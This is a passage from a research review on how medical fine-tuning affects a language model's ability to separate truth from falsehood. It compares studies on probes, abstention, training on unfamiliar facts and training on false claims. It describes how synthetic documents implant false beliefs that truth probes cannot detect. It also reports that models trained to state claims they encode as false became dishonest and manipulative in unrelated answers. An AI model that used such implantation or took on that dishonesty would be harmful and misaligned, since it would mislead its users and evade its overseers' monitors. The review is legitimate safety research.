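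To study what did change, Tanwar and colleagues defined the tuning vector, which is the specialist's weights minus the parent's:

T = θ_specialist − θ_parent.

They subtracted this vector from each specialist and tested the result on ten medical benchmarks. Subtracting all of T gives back the parent by definition, so the result should score the same as the parent.

| Specialist | Specialist's average accuracy | After subtracting the tuning vector | Parent's accuracy |
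|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Aloe-8B-Alpha | 72.4% | 25.3% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | 80.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |
| MediPhi | 79.3% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The Qwen and Phi results closely match their parents', but the Llama result is 44 points below its parent's. A model with the parent's weights should not do far worse than the parent, although Tanwar and colleagues treat the drop as evidence that the tuning vector matters for performance. The most likely explanation is that they prompted the altered model in the same way as the specialist, and a base model may perform poorly with an assistant's format. The altered Llama model gave validly formatted answers only 55% of the time, compared with 95% for the parent in its own test. The 25.3% result is therefore weak evidence about where medical knowledge is stored.

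Tanwar and colleagues also report that much of the change in two of the three feed-forward matrices lay outside the directions that the parent's weights mainly use, which they interpret as new knowledge. But those two matrices have several times more outputs than inputs, so the parent's weights can cover only a fraction of the output directions, and even a random change would fall mostly outside that fraction.

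### Why a small average change proves little

If the weights have the same overall size before and after fine-tuning, even a cosine similarity of 0.9975 means a change about 7% as large as the weights themselves, and 0.9998 means a change of about 2%. The effect on the model's separation of fact from fiction depends on where in the weights the change occurs.

Fine-tuning could erase a model's truth direction with almost no effect on a similarity score, because the truth direction is a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose an activation has a squared length of 100, and its component along the truth direction contributes 1 of that. If fine-tuning erased only this component, the old and new activations would have a cosine similarity of √0.99, or about 0.995, but a probe that read this direction would do no better than chance.

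Tanwar and colleagues' own measurements show that small changes can have large effects. When they switched off the most active 1% of neurons in the Llama and Qwen models, medical performance fell by 20% on average, and switching off 5% cut it by 63%. They also found a weight similarity of 0.9993 between Llama-3-8B and its Instruct version, but in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Du and colleagues found that post-training raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 21% to 98%.

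The 100 million tokens came from real biomedical articles, which seldom mention drugs that don't exist. A fine-tuned model could therefore process ordinary articles just as its base model did and still have lost whatever distinguished "dimicillin" from "ampicillin".

*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) provides more direct evidence on inheritance by testing whether a medical model can use truth-related information from a general one. The researchers used 292 general examples to score how well parts of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 separate truthful from hallucinated answers. They then applied those scores to LLaVA-Med, a medical model that takes images and text. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on 500 questions about CT scans rose from 48.8% to 55.0%.

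That is 31 more correct answers, which suggests that some useful structure carries over from a general language model to a medical one. But the scores measured whether an answer fits the context supplied with it, not whether it is true of the world. A successful transfer also does not rule out some loss.

### Honesty that falls and returns

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues most directly that fine-tuning damages expression but spares knowledge. It divides honesty into recognising the limits of one's knowledge and expressing that recognition faithfully. Its tests measure what this report calls abstention.

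Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts. They then tested it on FalseQA, which contains questions with false premises. Such a question might ask how many wings a horse uses to fly. As training went on, the model became much less likely to decline these questions.

Shi and colleagues next trained the damaged model on examples whose correct answer is "I don't know". Its honesty score rebounded sharply after only 60 weight updates. They argue that a model could hardly relearn its whole knowledge boundary that quickly, so the boundary must have survived.

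Shi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe on the fine-tuned model, and it separated answerable from unanswerable FalseQA questions with a high AUROC in every layer. Probes fitted on the parent model also worked on the fine-tuned model without refitting. This is stronger evidence than a new probe's success, because it shows that the direction the probe uses had not rotated much. They report the same pattern after full fine-tuning as after LoRA.

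### Repairing selected neurons

If the fault is in how the model expresses what it knows, a small intervention might repair it. Shi and colleagues designed one that restores some weights to their values before fine-tuning. Here a "neuron" is one row of a weight matrix.

1. Take 128 examples that test honesty and 128 from the fine-tuning task. For each neuron, measure how sensitive the model's error is to that neuron's weights, using the average squared gradient. This gives an honesty score, s_hon, and a task score, s_task.
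2. Rank the neurons in each layer by s_hon × log(s_hon / s_task), and keep the top half. A neuron with scores of 4 and 1 gets 4 × ln 4, or about 5.5. A neuron that scores 4 on both gets zero, because restoring it could harm the task.
3. Find the 40% of layers in which fine-tuning changed these neurons most. Half the neurons in 40% of the layers makes 20% of the parameters.
4. Reset those neurons to the parent's values.
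5. Adjust the reset neurons so that each layer's output on the honesty examples stays close to the parent's. Shi and colleagues call this step compensation. It is needed because the reset neurons now work alongside others that fine-tuning has changed.

The repair took under four minutes, compared with 9 to 43 minutes for methods that retrained the model on thousands of examples.

Shi and colleagues tested it on the HotpotQA model and on a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They used five honesty benchmarks and two measures. The F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of declined questions that are unanswerable. The abstention gap is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. The table shows averages over the five benchmarks.

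| Model | HotpotQA: F1 | HotpotQA: gap | MedMCQA: F1 | MedMCQA: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 52.0 | 31.1 | 57.2 | 34.6 |
| Retrained on "I don't know" examples | 70.6 | 33.4 | 67.0 | 23.7 |
| Random neurons reset, with compensation | 65.4 | 36.3 | 67.4 | 40.4 |
| Selected neurons reset, no compensation | 66.0 | 33.1 | 65.7 | 41.8 |
| Full repair | 72.8 | 42.6 | 73.0 | 46.2 |

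The full repair had the best results on both F1 and the gap, and it left task accuracy almost unchanged, from 30.7% to 30.3% on HotpotQA and steady at 10.3% on MedMCQA. Resetting random neurons with compensation achieved about two thirds of the full repair's gain in F1 and about half its gain in the gap. Selecting which neurons to reset therefore helps, but much of the benefit doesn't depend on finding "honesty neurons".

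F1 is a poor measure here because a model can raise it by declining almost every question. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that always declines has an F1 of 66.7. Several of the repaired and retrained models score close to that on individual benchmarks, so the gap better measures whether a model can distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

On FalseQA, the benchmark behind the probing result, the repair narrowed the MedMCQA model's gap from 28.6 to 25.7, while F1 rose from 58.5 to 69.4. If the set contains equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, these figures imply that the model went from declining about 50% of the unanswerable questions to 84%, and from declining about 22% of the answerable ones to 59%. Results were better on the benchmark of non-existent concepts, which is closest to the dimicillin question, where the model's gap rose from 20.6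 to 39.7.

The medical result has two other limits. The model's accuracy of 10.3% is below the 25% that guessing would earn on a four-option exam, so Shi and colleagues presumably scored the answers in some stricter way. Even if so, the model is a weak stand-in for a working medical specialist. Their main comparison also omits the parent model's honesty scores, so readers can't check the headline figure that the method recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty.

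### From "still decodable" to "still known"

The repair cannot show whether the fine-tuned model had kept its knowledge boundary, because it copies weights from the parent. Restoring a fifth of the parent's parameters might bring the boundary back even if fine-tuning had destroyed it. The evidence that the boundary survived therefore comes from the probes and the rapid recovery.

A simpler explanation for the recovery is that the model relearned a style. Sixty updates may be enough to teach a model to say "I don't know" more often, regardless of what it knows. The averages in the table fit this explanation. Retraining the HotpotQA model on "I don't know" examples raised F1 by 18.6 points but widened the gap by only 2.3. For the MedMCQA model, F1 rose by 9.8 points and the gap shrank by 10.9. After retraining, both models declined more questions but got little or no better at choosing which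 ones to decline.

The probes may be detecting odd pairings of words, such as a horse and wings, which often appear in questions with false premises. A classifier could learn to spot these pairings without any access to the model's stored knowledge. The high scores in every layer are a reason to suspect this, since the earliest layers do little more than encode the words. Fine-tuning on trivia is unlikely to disrupt that encoding, so the probe could score well even if the knowledge boundary had disappeared.

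Such cues can strongly affect medical probes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes performed worse after a change of corpus, even when both corpora were sets of exam questions. A useful control would be to train a classifier on only the words of the FalseQA questions. If it scored nearly as well as the probe, the probe's success would be weak evidence about the model's knowledge.

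Higher separability after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily mean that a model distinguishes truth from falsehood better, either. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports on five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. Before fine-tuning, the best probes separated honest from dishonest conditions with AUROCs between 0.725 and 0.838. Afterwards the scores were 0.162 to 0.275 higher, and in four of the models the probes transferred almost perfectly to a different set of questions. Training on wrong answers is unlikely to have improved the models' grasp of the truth, and the paper warns that the probes may be detecting traces of the fine-tuning.

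Even if the probes of Shi and colleagues do detect the knowledge boundary, they separate questions that have answers from questions that don't, rather than true statements from false ones. A specialist model could still flag a question about the invented drug dimicillin as odd, yet no longer encode which of two real drugs treats angina. The opposite could also happen.

Their diagnosis is still plausible. Applying the parent model's probe without refitting it is a demanding test, and Du and colleagues found similar stability with statements that were actually true or false. Supervised fine-tuning on a modest set of questions therefore probably changes how a model responds more than what it encodes. None of these probing experiments examined continued pretraining on millions of articles, so they don't support the same conclusion about it.

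### A direct test

The missing experiment would apply a three-way truth probe to a medical model and the exact model it was fine-tuned from. Most of the materials already exist. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's medical statements include about 5,900 that are true or false and 1,000 about invented drugs, and Dies and colleagues added 804 about fictional drugs. Phi-3.5-Instruct and MediPhi would be a suitable pair, as would Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Meditron model built from it, because both starting models are already tuned as assistants.

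A third model would help identify the cause. Researchers could fine-tune the same parent on an equal amount of non-medical text, with the same method and settings. If this control model lost as much separation between fact and fiction as the specialist, the loss would come from further training in general rather than from medical content.

The statements also need the set of equally rare real drugs proposed above. Researchers should match the real and invented names for length and typical endings, or the probe could separate them by spelling.

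Researchers should give both models the same statements. They should fit a probe on the parent and apply it to both models, then fit a new probe on the specialist. They should also choose the best layer for each model separately. Otherwise, the parent's probe might fail on the specialist merely because the signal had moved to another layer. Dies and colleagues list layer 16 as the best for medical statements in Med42 and layer 19 in Bio-Medical-Llama, although the two models have the same size and number of layers.

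The probe results become informative when set beside the specialist's own answers about the same drugs:

| Parent's probe on the specialist | New probe on the specialist | Specialist's answers, compared with the parent's | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | As good | No damage detected |
| Works | Works | Worse | The model encodes the difference but expresses it less well |
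| Fails | Works | As good or worse | The truth direction has moved, and any monitor needs refitting |
| Fails | Fails | Worse | The signal has weakened or taken a form that a linear probe misses |

The most important error is classifying a claimed use of an invented drug as true. The researchers should report it separately for the probe and for the answers, because a single overall score would hide it. They should also run a classifier on the text alone and a control task with random labels, to find out how much of the probe's score comes from wording or memorisation. To check whether the specialist still uses the signal, they could shift its activations along the new direction and measure the effect on its answers, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did with general models.

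The test set also needs to be large, because fine-tuning may raise the error rate only slightly. If 250 of the 1,000 statements about invented drugs are set aside for testing, an error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so a rise from 10% to 12% would probably go unnoticed. Comparing the two models statement by statement would narrow the margin somewhat, but a hospital that wants to detect a two-point rise would still need several thousand invented drugs.

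## Training experiments with true facts the model did not know

Several groups have run controlled training experiments in which they varied whether the model already knew the facts they trained it to state.

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains a question about which company makes an obscure drug, along with the correct answer. If the parent model already links the drug to the company, training strengthens the link. If it doesn't, the easiest way to reduce the training error may be to name a plausible company whenever a similar question appears. Even though every answer in the set is true, the model may still learn to answer such questions whether or not it has learned the relevant fact.

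### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) describes the original experiment on this idea, which John Schulman and others had proposed as a conjecture. The experiment used Google's PaLM 2-S base model and short factual questions such as "Where is Benedict located?"

They put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which made 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

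- Highly known (24% of facts): the top answer was right in all ten prompts.
- Maybe known (23%): the top answer was right in some prompts.
- Weakly known (17%): the top answer was always wrong, but at least one sampled answer was right.
- Unknown (36%): all 170 answers were wrong.

Next they built training sets of equal size with different shares of facts the model did not know. They trained a model on each set for up to 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and tested it on other questions.

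The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. When training stopped at that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the model reproduced every training answer, and the unknown examples had reduced its accuracy on other questions in proportion to their share of the data.

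A simple equation describes the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples).

For a training set in which half the examples are unknown, the equation predicts 40.6% accuracy when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned everything. Measured accuracy for that mixture fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% at the end of training. The equation explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. An equation of the same form also fits accuracy on questions about kinds of fact absent from training, with coefficients less than half as large.

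The equation shows only a correlation, since a model that has learned more unknown examples has usually also trained for longer. The comparison with and without the unknown examples is better evidence of cause, as is the result for highly known facts. A model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of questions about highly known facts at the early stop but 55.8% at the end of training, while a model trained only on highly known facts stayed above 98%.

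### Wrong answers that copy the training labels

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how models answer unfamiliar questions. They proposed that a model falls back on a "blind guess" learned in training. This guess is the single distribution of answers, the same for every question, that gives the lowest total error over all the unfamiliar training examples.

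They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. On unfamiliar test questions, the predictions of the model trained on the first set moved towards an even spread, and those of the model trained on the second set moved towards B and C.

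In a second experiment, with open trivia questions, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. A control model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but these were not tied to unfamiliar questions, and how often it abstained did not depend on familiarity. Adding examples of abstention to a medical training set may therefore achieve little unless they use questions that are unfamiliar to the parent model.

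Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on the set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. When training was stopped early, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

If the blind-guess account is right, a specialist model trained on questions in which every unfamiliar drug name comes with a definition should supply one for "dimicillin" too. But the account concerns questions the model could never answer, so it doesn't by itself explain why a model would start to miss factual questions it used to answer correctly.

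### Larger models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but later studies have found the same effect in models with up to 70 billion parameters. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama 3 models on 1,920 facts for one epoch. The table gives accuracy on well-known facts that were not in the training set.

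| Experiment | Model | Share of unknown facts | Accuracy after training on known facts only | Accuracy after training with unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | PaLM 2-S | 100% | 98.4% | 55.8% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 95–97% | 85–86% |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 100% | 93.2% | 83.5% |
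| Ye and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | 100% | 89.8% | 72.1% |

Most of the rows are hard to compare because they differ in training length and test questions, but the last two come from the same experiment. In that experiment, the larger model lost more than the smaller one on the topics used in training (17.8 points against 9.7) and slightly less on other topics (6.6 against 8.1), so greater size did not consistently reduce the loss.

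Low-rank adaptation doesn't prevent the problem either. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used it to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts it didn't know. The model became more confident and rarely declined to answer, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell as the number of new facts rose.

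### Whether the old facts are gone

When a model starts to get a question wrong after training, the training may have erased the fact or only stopped the model from retrieving it. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, proved in a theoretical model that retrieval can fail even when the fact is still stored. Training on poorly stored facts can lead a model to ignore the name in the question and give a generic, plausible answer.

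Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found signs of this in real models. They invented 3,000 people, taught a model about 2,000 of them, and fine-tuned it on questions about known or unknown people. The more unknown people the questions covered, the less weight the model's attention gave to the name in the question.

They also trained a model on unknown people and finished with a smaller set of examples about known ones. When known people made up a fifth of the data, accuracy on a separate group of known people returned almost to the level of a model trained only on known people. The final examples contained nothing about the people in the test, so the model must have retained at least most of those facts rather than relearned them. This is stronger evidence of retention than the quick recovery that Shi and colleagues reported,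 because here the model had to give correct answers, not just decline more often.

Kaplan and colleagues instead emphasise interference between similar names. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B that invented places lie in real countries, giving some places city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. After the model was trained on a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the city-like names but by at most 4 with the codes. In a test with 10,000 facts, they varied how closely the invented names resembled those of real cities. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with similarity, from 2.1 to 10.3 points.

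Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links a representation of each subject to an answer. To a first approximation, one training step on a new subject j changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

change = η × (push towards y) × ρ,

where η is the learning rate and ρ is the overlap between the representations of j and h. If "Bergadena" and "Milan" overlap strongly, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. The theory predicts which names will suffer most, not by how much.

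Kaplan and colleagues argue that a general habit of guessing can't explain the difference between names and codes, since both sets contained the same number of unknown facts. But a model could learn to guess only when a name looks like the ones in training. The places were also invented, and Gekhman and colleagues avoided made-up facts because they might behave differently from real ones.

Researchers also disagree about where the damage occurs. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that attention patterns barely changed and attributed the damage to the feed-forward layers, which store associations. But their models had only 44 million parameters and were trained only on synthetic biographies. In larger models, failed retrieval is the more likely cause of much of the loss, given the late-dose result, though interference may also weaken some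 stored facts.

### What early stopping can and cannot do

Early stopping worked for Gekhman and colleagues because the model learned the unknown facts last, so a model stopped early has learned few of them. A developer who only wants to teach an answer format loses little, but one who wants to add new medical facts would stop training before the model had learned most of them.

Stopping after a fixed number of epochs is not a safe rule, either. The two Llama 3 models showed losses after one epoch. Dang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B for one epoch. When all the training questions about one attribute, such as year of birth, were about unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for known people was 74% lower than in a model trained on known people. The small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained lost old facts within the first few hundred steps, before they had learned much about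 the new people. Developers therefore need to track accuracy on a separate set of known facts during training and stop when it falls.

Self-distillation looks more promising when the goal is to teach new facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model on known facts for one epoch and froze a copy of it. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts together, penalizing it whenever its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before.

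### Continued pretraining

There is less evidence about continued pretraining. Dang and colleagues found the same damage with next-word prediction, and it grew with the number of weight updates. In a short run, training on unknown birth years reduced accuracy on known ones from 65.5% to 56.0%. With ten times as much data, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 13.0%. But the training text consisted of question-and-answer pairs joined together, so the experiment is weak evidence about training on journal articles.

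In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Wikipedia or on instructions and inserted one odd passage at a time, written in ordinary prose, for 20 to 40 consecutive updates. After a passage that linked joy with the colour vermilion, the model also began to suggest vermilion as the colour of polluted water and human skin. This mostly happened when the model had given the key word a probability below 1 in 1,000 before seeing the passage, so developers could screen for risky passages before training. However, many of the passages were fanciful or false, and each appeared far more often than a typical journal article would.

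Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, provide the best view of a realistic medical training run. They trained eight Qwen assistants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. They saved 18 checkpoints per model and merged each with the original assistant to preserve its ability to follow instructions. They then used medical exam questions to measure the merged checkpoints' knowledge, and had another language model compare their free-text answers with the original assistant's.

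The judge's preference reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion. Scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, but factuality kept improving until the end. The shift in which tokens the model produces, which can be measured without a judge, reached 90% after 1.9 billion tokens. The difference in speed between preference and exam accuracy is uncertain, because only six models had usable curves for both and the test for a difference gave p = 0.06.

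A checkpoint taken midway may therefore sound like a specialist before it has a specialist's knowledge. If the exam gain follows a saturating curve that reaches 90% at 3.5 billion tokens, the model has about 67% of that gain at 1.7 billion, when the preference score is already at 90%. That gap is moderate, but someone who judged the model by its prose would not notice it. The final checkpoints are not all reliable either, since only two of the eight models ended above their originals on health conversations scored with criteria written by physicians.

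These curves show how quickly the models gained medical knowledge and style, not whether they lost anything. Doll and colleagues saw no severe forgetting on general benchmarks, but they did not test whether the models declined to answer. Merging the models with the original assistant may also have undone some damage.

### From trivia to medical corpora

The main finding probably also applies to supervised fine-tuning on short medical questions, which has the same form as the trivia experiments. A developer can sort these questions by whether the parent model already answers them correctly, then check whether training on the ones it misses does harm. The size of the effect will depend on the number of missed questions, and a strong parent model may already answer most of a standard exam set correctly.

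Medical articles differ more from the experiments' training data. They restate many familiar facts alongside new ones, which may protect old knowledge as known examples did in the experiments. They also describe the same finding in several ways and attach conditions to it. There is no established method for sorting the facts in such text into known and unknown, and Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need changes for long answers.

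Two features of medicine could make the damage worse. Drug names resemble one another by design, so if interference depends on similarity, training a model on a new drug ending in "-cillin" could make it less accurate about ampicillin. Facts about rare diseases are also likely to be ones that the parent model gets right only some of the time. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Kaplan and colleagues tested, accuracy on such facts fell by 18 to 19 points, compared with 11 to 12 points for facts the models reliably got right.

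Methods for making models more factual may not carry over to specialized domains either. *KnowTuning* (2024) reports that two such methods produced fewer correct facts than plain supervised fine-tuning in medical question answering, and suggests that the models lacked the medical knowledge to benefit from them.

None of these experiments trained a model on true but unfamiliar medical facts and then asked it about drugs that don't exist. They show that training on unfamiliar facts can make a model worse at stating facts it had already learned, but not that it makes the model more likely to accept an invented drug as real.

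## Training experiments with claims the model takes to be false

Medical text also contains claims that contradict what a model has already learned. Some are false, such as textbook errors and retracted findings, while others are correct updates. If a model learned from older articles that a treatment works, a revised guideline advising against it conflicts with what the model learned, just as a false claim would. The experiments below use false claims, so they don't directly test how models respond to true updates.

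### Implanting a false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how thoroughly training can replace something a model knows. Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. It has four steps:

1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
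2. Use another language model to generate 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and to revise them.
3. Mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that the trained model is less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. Train the model to predict the next word of all these documents, using LoRA.

This training is closer to continued pretraining than the trivia experiments were, although no real corpus repeats one claim in 40,000 documents. The model typically began to treat a claim as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens.

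Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One was the medical claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous approval in the United States. In fact, the approval was controversial, and a recall followed.

They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility and tested "belief depth" in three ways.

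- **Generality.** The model should use the claim in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. After training on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, a model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** The model should keep the claim under pressure. The researchers told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that made the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.
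- **Internal representation.** Truth probes should classify the implanted claim in the same way as genuine facts.

Most of the implanted claims passed the first two tests, but the egregious ones were brittle. For example, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but called it an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. Letting a model reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made little difference for any grade of claim.

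On the third test, a standard truth probe classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same when the researchers argued for the claim in the prompt instead of training the model on it, even though prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged. A standard probe therefore can't distinguish a claim that a model has adopted from one that it is assuming only for one conversation. This fits Ying and colleagues' finding that truth probes also respond to truth within a story.

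Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true from false statements, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for each topic. The training labels marked the other implanted falsehoods as false, so the probe could use any trace that implanted falsehoods had in common.

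| Grade of claim | Example | Result of the harder probe | Effect of labelling the documents as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Missed every claim | Little or none |
| Earlier event, conceivable but false | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Missed three of five | Little or none |
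| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Detected | Little or none |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Detected | Weaker belief |

Even a probe designed to detect the falsehoods introduced by fine-tuning could not distinguish the most plausible ones from genuine knowledge. This is the clearest evidence so far that fine-tuning can change a model's internal representations as well as its outputs.

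The claims that the probe detected are harder to interpret, because a model may represent a claim differently without treating it as false. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe relied partly on features related to how normal a text is. The probe may therefore have detected the style of the training documents.

The training also made the models less likely to abstain. When asked about events after its training data ended, the parent model declined to answer about half the time. The trained models, which had learned a wrong answer, declined 20% of the time.

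### Documents that carry a warning

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a warning stops a model from believing the claims in a false document. They began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts, and another labeled the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". The notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others.

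When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models readily pointed out the warning notices and identified the contents as false. But next-word training on the same documents led them to state the contents as fact. A model that can tell fact from fiction when asked can therefore still learn fiction as fact during training.

A retraction notice on a journal article is a similar label. Slocum and colleagues did not test retraction notices, but their results suggest that a notice alone would not stop a model from learning a plausible finding. Removing the article from the training data is probably safer. The same applies to invented case histories, which are usually written to be plausible.

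The apparent authority of a source also made almost no difference, whether the documents credited the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. Training instilled a claim more effectively when the documents stated it directly and agreed with one another.

Labelling did work when Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations in which a system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation) described the false world and told the model to pretend that it was real. When they removed the prompt after training, the models no longer asserted the claims. The researchers suggest that the training had changed how the models play a role rather than how they normally answer. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents instead protected the models only partly.

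### Training on answers of increasing wrongness

Training can therefore lead a model to state a falsehood without taking it to be true, but such training may have side effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, fine-tuned to write insecure code, also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues asked whether training on false answers with no harmful content could have the same effect.

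The researchers used questions on school-level maths, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. A language model wrote wrong answers to each question, then rewrote them three times to make them more wrong. Another model rated every answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers divided the answers into five levels of wrongness. For a trivia question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the level 1 answer was Madrid, the level 3 answer was London, and the level 5 answer was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

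They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level in each subject and asked the models open questions unrelated to the training. In maths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four subjects, misalignment rose with the parent model's disbelief in the training answers, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of questions and above 0.7 on another. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so damage to the models' abilities doesn't explain the result.

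The researchers also measured in three ways what the models retained about the subjects themselves, and the measures disagreed:

- **Generated answers.** Asked new questions of the same type, the models gave answers about as wrong as those in their training data.
- **Multiple-choice probabilities.** Given the true answer and one wrong answer from each level, the models still assigned the highest probability to the true one.
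- **Truth probe.** The more extreme the training data, the less well a probe separated the true answer from answers of the trained level.

A hospital could therefore conclude that a model had kept the truth, lost it or partly lost it, depending on which one of these measures the hospital used. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement between measures "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

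The difference in results across the three measures doesn't neatly match the difference between what a model encodes and what it outputs, because two of the measures test outputs. The models learned to give wrong answers to open questions, and this may not have carried over to multiple-choice questions. Medical exams are mostly multiple choice, so a specialist model could pass one while giving wrong answers in conversation.

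### Changing one fact at a time

Training a model on thousands of absurd answers is unrealistic, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues next changed single facts, as a developer might when updating a model. They started with 20 facts and kept the 12 on which the parent model clearly favoured the true version. The other eight all concerned events after the model's training data ended. The results therefore apply to updates that contradict what the model learned in training, such as a reversed guideline, rather than to drugs too new to appear in its training data.

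For each fact, they built a dataset from 120 user questions. They generated the answers by telling a model to respond incorrectly to questions on the topic, using a given false claim, and never to acknowledge that the claim was false. They removed this instruction before training. A matching dataset answered the same questions using the true fact.

After training, every model stated its false claim. To see how strongly each still encoded the truth, the researchers ran true and false statements through a truth probe and calculated

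surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. If the true statements average 3, the false ones average 1 and s is 0.8, the surviving belief is 2.5. A value below zero means that the false claim has overtaken the true one.

The models with the highest surviving belief were the most misaligned. Across facts, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on the other. The 0.96 appears to exclude a false claim about Pluto, which caused more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted. The 0.77 is imprecise because it is based on only 12 facts, and the true value could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.93.

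Here, the models that kept the truth signal most clearly were also the most likely to give harmful answers on other subjects. This is uncomfortable because a surviving signal normally looks like a good sign for monitoring and repair.

A possible explanation is that training a model to state a claim it still encodes as false rewards it for behaving like a dishonest speaker, and that behaviour may spread. A model that has adopted the claim can state it and still behave like an honest speaker. After training on the graded wrong answers, the models' activations on neutral questions moved furthest in the directions associated with dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulation, which fits this account.

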